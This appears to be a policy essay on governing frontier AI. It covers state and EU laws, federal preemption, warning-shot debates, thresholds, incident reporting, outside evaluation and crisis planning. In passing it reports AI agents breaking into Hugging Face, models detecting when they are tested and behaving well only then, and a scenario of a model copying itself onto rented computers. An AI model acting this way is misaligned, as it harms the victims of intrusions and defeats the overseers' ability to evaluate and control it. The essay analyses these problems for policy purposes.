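Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same senator. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

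New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has adopted a law as well.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its rules for developers of the largest models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer and, in a serious case, order the model withdrawn from the European market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, and their effect will depend on whether the Commission is willing to use them against American companies.

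These laws also affect how one measures the delay. The earlier date for the first binding measure, October 2023, is that of an order Trump revoked after fifteen months. If a measure has to last to count, the European duties of August 2025 are a better choice, and the delay since the British report of 2014 grows from almost nine years to almost eleven.

The federal government has tried to stop some of the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it then died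 in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who plans to bring it back. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Utah's legislators had a modest measure ready, and the White House opposed it. The legislators had not concluded that prevention was impossible.

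In Congress, the main dispute is over how much state law a federal law should override. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft published in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have set aside state AI laws for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed such a freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel where Fiefia, one of the signers, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said on the same panel that companies need one consistent standard across fifty states, and that conflicting rules fall hardest on small businesses.

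Schruers has a point about conflicting rules, but avoiding conflict does not require a weak federal rule. Replacing California's law with a looser federal one would reduce prevention overall, even though it would be Congress's first serious action on AI safety. Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only less strict state laws. Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of November.

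Some legislators want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had "an obligation to pass laws" because technology executives could not be trusted to police themselves. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes other proposals, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach.

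The elections of November 2026 made some of this more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But they would still need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans to override him. Because that would be difficult, Trump's remark about guardrails has some practical importance.

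Public opinion favours restraint, though less clearly than campaigners suggest. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Because data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, many voters may have been thinking about their utility bills.

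### The case against restraint

The best argument against slowing down is that a country that does so alone gives up fairly certain medical and economic benefits for a reduction in risk that may be close to nothing. Somebody else would build the same systems a little later, perhaps with less care. The country also loses a means of defence. When OpenAI set its agents to test its own security in September, they found a flaw in widely used software, and the company reported it so that others could protect themselves. A hostile government with the strongest models would find such flaws first and would not report them.

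This argument is strong against a long halt by one country but weak against the measures governments have adopted. Publishing a safety plan and reporting a break-in take some lawyers' time, but nobody has shown that they delay a model by even a month. The argument also assumes that the leading country is the more careful one, which was easier to believe before July 2026. Trump is also wrong that China has no guardrails. Since 2023 it has required companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment, although those rules are mostly about political content.

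A second objection is that talk of catastrophe leads to bad policy. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening legislators into passing rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The objection could hold even if the accusation is false. Nobody can refute a forecast about a machine that does not exist yet, so it can seem to justify any law. Executives' estimates also sound more exact than they are. Amodei's one-in-four chance of things going "really, really badly" was a personal judgment that no data could confirm. Frightened legislators may also write rules quickly and find them hard to repeal.

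The state laws partly address the worry about small competitors because they place their main duties on the largest developers. In California's law and Utah's bill, the strictest rules apply only to companies that have at least $500 million in annual revenue and train models using computing power above a very high threshold.

The complaint about unprovable forecasts was also stronger before the summer of 2026. Legislators can now write rules about break-ins that have already happened, without taking any view on extinction. But the incidents don't show that a future system could permanently escape human control. They are good evidence for compulsory incident reports and independent audits, and much weaker evidence for the permanent ban that Sanders wants.

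## What the record is taken to imply for AI policy

Long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people who worry about AI were arguing over what a warning shot, a frightening but limited accident, would do. Some hoped it would move governments to act. Others expected governments to ignore it or learn the wrong lesson from it. Both sides argue mostly from history, and they argue most about Covid-19.

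### Would a warning shot help?

Pessimists have argued since 2022 that the pandemic tested governments and that they failed. Before 2020 some biosecurity experts wanted to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious in order to study them. Then Covid-19 killed millions of people, and nobody could rule out that it had come from a laboratory. Few researchers do this work and it earns little money, so a ban would have caused little economic loss. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world in August 2025, although the American government seemed inclined to stop paying for it. AI is far more profitable and its dangers are harder to picture, so pessimists expect governments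 to fail to restrict it too.

Critics reply that this is one policy on one subject. The American government reacted strongly to the September 2001 attacks, helped secure the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons after its collapse, and began looking for asteroids before any had hit a city. Pessimists answer that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That may be true, but it depends on how hard AI is to control, and the pandemic provides no evidence about that.

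A more hopeful view gained ground in late 2023, after Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit. It holds that heavy regulation will come by default, because people can watch AI improve from year to year and governments will tighten the rules as they did for earlier technologies. One advocate estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. On this view, the bigger worry is that the rules will be bad. A 1998 US law, for example, made it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for people who had every right to copy the material, and may have discouraged useful research on computer security.

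A further argument, first made in 2026, is that no warning shot is needed. The reasoning is that politicians could wait for a disaster with most earlier risks because they would probably survive it. An AI beyond human control might kill them too, so once they understand this they should treat it like the threat of war. The most common comparison is with the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood before anyone had tested one. But the bomb is a poor precedent for restraint, because the American officials who understood its power built it. Fear for their own survival made leaders take the subject seriously but did not make them agree, and the first binding limit came nineteen years after Bohr's warning.

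Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a disaster would teach the right lesson. They think a superintelligent system that attacked people would leave no time to react, so any accident that serves as a warning will come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping design a pathogen, AI companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, or that the country now needs better AI to defend itself against pandemics. Either lesson would speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

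They acknowledge that a small disaster could instead lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if a much weaker system caused it. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq, a country that had little to do with the attacks of September 2001. Some American officials already wanted to remove the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could use an AI accident in the same way, but only if some of them were already prepared to push for a ban.

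The argument's assumption about superintelligence is speculative, but its practical conclusion, that a shock helps whoever has a proposal ready, doesn't depend on that assumption. For example, NASA's plan for an asteroid search was already two years old when a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

### The predictions and the events of 2026

The incidents of July 2026 did little lasting damage, so they are a weak test of these predictions. None of the predictions fits the response completely.

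Yudkowsky and Soares had described the reaction to earlier signs of trouble as a collective shrug. The response this time was stronger than the pessimists expected, and included OpenAI's pauses, the Senate's draft bill and the White House accord. But the pessimists were right about binding federal law, since the accord is voluntary and Congress had passed nothing by early December.

People who expected regulation by default and people who think no warning shot is needed can both point to California, New York and the European Union, which all adopted laws before July. However, the default view also implied that rules would tighten as models improved, and American federal policy loosened between 2023 and 2025 while models were improving quickly. The prediction about 2035 is still open. Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the break-ins, which is some evidence against the expectation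 that politicians would fear for their own lives.

Trump gave the task force that oversees the accord the job of keeping America ahead, which is some evidence for the prediction that officials will draw the wrong lesson. The draft bills in Congress don't fit that prediction, because a power to block unsafe models would apply however capable the models were.

Four months before the break-ins, the think tank Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which argued that rapid progress on international rules might be possible only after a crisis. The paper compared three past crises. The 2008 financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, and its causes were fairly clear. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act, and lasting rules followed. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than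 200,000 computers in a day and locked files at about a third of England's health service trusts. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no international body had the job of making them. After Covid-19, governments argued about the virus's origin and who was to blame, and the World Health Organization could not compel anyone to act.

By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in should have led to no international response, since the harm was small and fell on a few companies. Yet about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Nobody has shown that the break-in caused the agreement, but the agreement suggests that modest ones are possible without a crisis on the scale of 2008. The Chatham House comparison also starts from crises, so, like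 the European histories of late lessons, it has no years without a crisis for comparison.

### How much evidence is enough?

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this timing problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on early signs may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong proof, the danger may arrive before the rules do. This is Collingridge's dilemma, except that governments have less time to act. If a dangerous ability doubled every six months and a law took two years to go from first draft to enforcement, the first models it applied to would have sixteen times the ability of the ones legislators studied.

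One response is to regulate only harms that have already happened. This keeps speculation out of the law, and it works fairly well for fraud or fake sexual images because there is plenty of evidence of both. For biological attacks or loss of control over AI, it means regulating only after the catastrophe that the rule should prevent.

After vetoing the stricter California bill in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence should include modelling, tests designed to make systems fail, and comparisons with earlier industries. They say that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI. Frisch and Peierls could make that prediction without a test in 1940 because physicists agreed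 on the theory, and no such theory exists for how an AI system will behave as it becomes more capable.

Their historical comparisons are more useful. The designers of the early internet built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had known about the weaknesses for years, but officials kept responding to single incidents while the insecure design spread. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The federal warning label introduced in 1966 was mild and overrode stronger efforts by the states, as critics fear a federal AI law might do now. Scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast global warming quite accurately while the company told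 the public that such forecasts were speculative.

In the tobacco and oil cases, companies held the best evidence and the government did not have it. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, and note that many have published safety policies. But they chose industries whose dangers had proved real, and a company whose secret files showed that its product was safe would be unlikely to become a case study.

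Evidence from models can also be contested. The California report cites the Stern Review, a British government study which estimated that ignoring climate change would cost at least 5 per cent of the world's output each year, while acting would cost about 1 per cent. William Nordhaus, an economist who worked on the Academy's 1983 report, objected that the result depended heavily on how much weight Stern gave to people in the distant future.

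It seems more sensible to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures than to apply one standard to everything. A duty to report accidents imposes little burden and needs little proof, as the arithmetic of doubtful warnings suggests, while a permanent ban on a technology needs much more. Less burdensome measures can also produce the evidence officials need before they decide on stricter ones, which is the main case for the remedies that follow.

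### Thresholds agreed in advance

Officials lose much of their time between acknowledging a danger and deciding how to respond. They could save some of that time by making what AI researchers call if-then commitments, which specify in advance what safeguards must be in place if a model can do certain dangerous things. They would still argue over costs, but they would do it before anyone was under pressure.

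Since the financial crisis, bank regulators have scored the largest banks on how much damage their failure would cause. A bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, so nobody has to persuade a minister to act at the time.

A threshold set in advance can fail if whoever reaches it simply revises it. AI companies can do this because they write their own policies, whereas a bank's formula is set by its regulator. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, adding conditions to its promise to pause. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policy had already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them. That is understandable for a company in a race, but it lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

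Thresholds can also measure the wrong thing. American and European rules have used the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easy to count. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless officials keep adjusting it. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem, but companies define such thresholds differently, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one.

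Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation that bear on how exact a threshold should be. Players pay into a common fund, and everyone suffers a large loss if the total falls short of a threshold. When players don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Nobody knows where the danger point is for AI. An agreed number would let each company and government see what the others had promised to do, though it would not remove that uncertainty.

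### Reporting accidents

Officials who never hear about near misses will acknowledge a danger late. The best-known remedy is in aviation, where American investigators receive reports of accidents and NASA runs a separate system for safety incidents, which is confidential so that people can admit mistakes without ruining their careers. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with reports on a narrow set of serious events and adjusting the list later. The burden on companies is small because they have to report only when something has gone wrong.

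Mandatory reporting would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But a company cannot report what it has not noticed, so the duty to report has to cover victims as well as developers.

A report is also useless if the recipient can't act on it. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization of possible international emergencies within a fixed time. The WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but Britain still lost February as time to prepare. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the new AI laws have the same problem. They assume that some agency can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but mostly do not say which agency should do this or how.

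A deeper problem with the comparison to aviation is that, for now, engineers would learn much less from reports about AI than from crash reports. Crash investigators can usually trace an accident to a part or a procedure and have it changed on every aircraft of that type. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI developers cannot do this, because they train their models instead of assembling them from parts they understand. When a model misbehaves, developers train it further until the behaviour becomes rare. Reports would still show how often something happens and whether it is getting worse.

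### Evaluation by outsiders

Independent testing of AI systems could provide the first credible warning before anyone gets hurt. American pesticide regulation is a reasonable precedent. Regulators evaluate studies of a chemical's toxicity and later re-evaluate products already in use. Farmers can still use pesticides, and the rules allow exemptions in emergencies.

AI companies disclose much less. In a 2024 transparency index, the major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for what they revealed about reducing risks and 15 per cent for their models' effects on the world. Many companies' terms of service also let them ban researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues favour giving such researchers legal protection like that for people who test computer security in good faith. The law that Newsom signed three months after their report leaves outside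 evaluation voluntary.

Evaluators who rely on a company for access or fees may go easy on it, a familiar weakness of auditing. AI models can also often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may show only that the model behaves well during tests. Pesticide testing does not have this second problem, because a pesticide's toxicity does not depend on whether it is being tested.

### Plans for a crisis

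Britain's national risk assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this method fails for AI because experts' forecasts differ too widely to support a useful ranking. They propose asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, however likely each one is.

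One of the team's examples is a model that copies itself onto rented computers. Without needing a forecast, officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally order the cloud company to switch the machines off. To avoid planning for a single fear, the team collected 28 scenarios on loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm. An American planning exercise in the 2000s lacked this variety, with 12 of its 15 scenarios involving terrorism.

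The team then asked whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Of the 13 capabilities the team rated, all but one needed preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government missing any one of them might fail altogether. These results deserve little weight, as the team concedes, because it rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each no more than twice, using its own judgment. But its most practical suggestion, to name a lead agency now for each kind of crisis, would be sensible whatever the ratings showed.

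Mengesha would extend the exercise to companies. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to move first. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to follow their plan.

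Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties before anyone is willing to sign them. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced CFCs and that strongly warm the climate. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments agreed. The example supports drafting early, but it is an odd choice for a paper about crises because no sudden disaster preceded the agreement. Chernobyl fits better, since governments adopted conventions on notifying one another of nuclear accidents and on sending help within five months of the 1986 accident. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994.

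A plan for AI could fail as Britain's pandemic strategy did if it covered only dealing with a disaster's effects and not preventing one. A government might also use emergency powers for purposes other than the emergency, so Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to be able to review those powers.

### Where the analogies break down

All of these proposals borrow from cases that differ from AI in ways that matter.

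People most often mention speed as the difference between AI and earlier risks. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, American law required belts in new cars from 1968, and most Americans in one 1984 poll still opposed having to wear them. Nobody expects to have that long with AI. Nuclear and health agencies also learned to coordinate over decades of smaller accidents, and Mengesha thinks there may not be time for that with AI. But the record includes faster dangers than AI. Covid-19 cases in Britain doubled about every four days, and governments that had prepared still acted in time.

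Ownership matters at least as much. The American government owned the bomb project and could stop it with an order, whereas private companies own the leading AI models, know the most about them, and can move some of their work abroad. AI is closer to CFCs, which private companies also made, and in both cases having few leading producers is an advantage. But CFC makers could sell a substitute, while an AI company that stops building more capable models has nothing equivalent to offer its customers.

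The nuclear comparison is weakest on benefits. Bigger bombs didn't make anyone richer, so governments could limit them without giving up much that voters wanted. More capable AI may bring new medicines and higher incomes, and nobody knows at what point further progress becomes dangerous. The seat belt comparison is misleading in the opposite direction, because a car drives just as well with belts as without. Some AI safety measures, including incident reports, also leave the technology just as useful, but a halt to development would give up any benefits of further progress.

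AI development is also harder to verify than nuclear testing. The Atomic Energy Commission believed in 1949 that it could detect a first Soviet test from a distance. Training an AI model produces no such signal, and the same data centre can train a dangerous model one month and run a shopping website the next. Nuclear plants posed a similar problem, and the consultants of 1946 proposed putting them under international ownership. No government has proposed this for data centres. Governments can count advanced chips because they come from a narrow supply chain, but better software can reduce the number of chips needed.

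Disagreement among experts may be the hardest difference to overcome between AI and the earlier cases. Physicists doubted in 1939 that a bomb was practical, and atmospheric chemists doubted in 1986 that chlorine had caused the ozone hole. Both groups knew which measurements would settle the question, and they had them within a few years. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some experts expect AI to cause harm on the scale of whole societies within months, while others think such harm is decades away. They have not agreed on an experiment that would change either side's mind. A government could fund the search for one now. Relative to what is at stake, this would cost about as little as the graphite and cadmium that the Uranium Committee bought in 1940.
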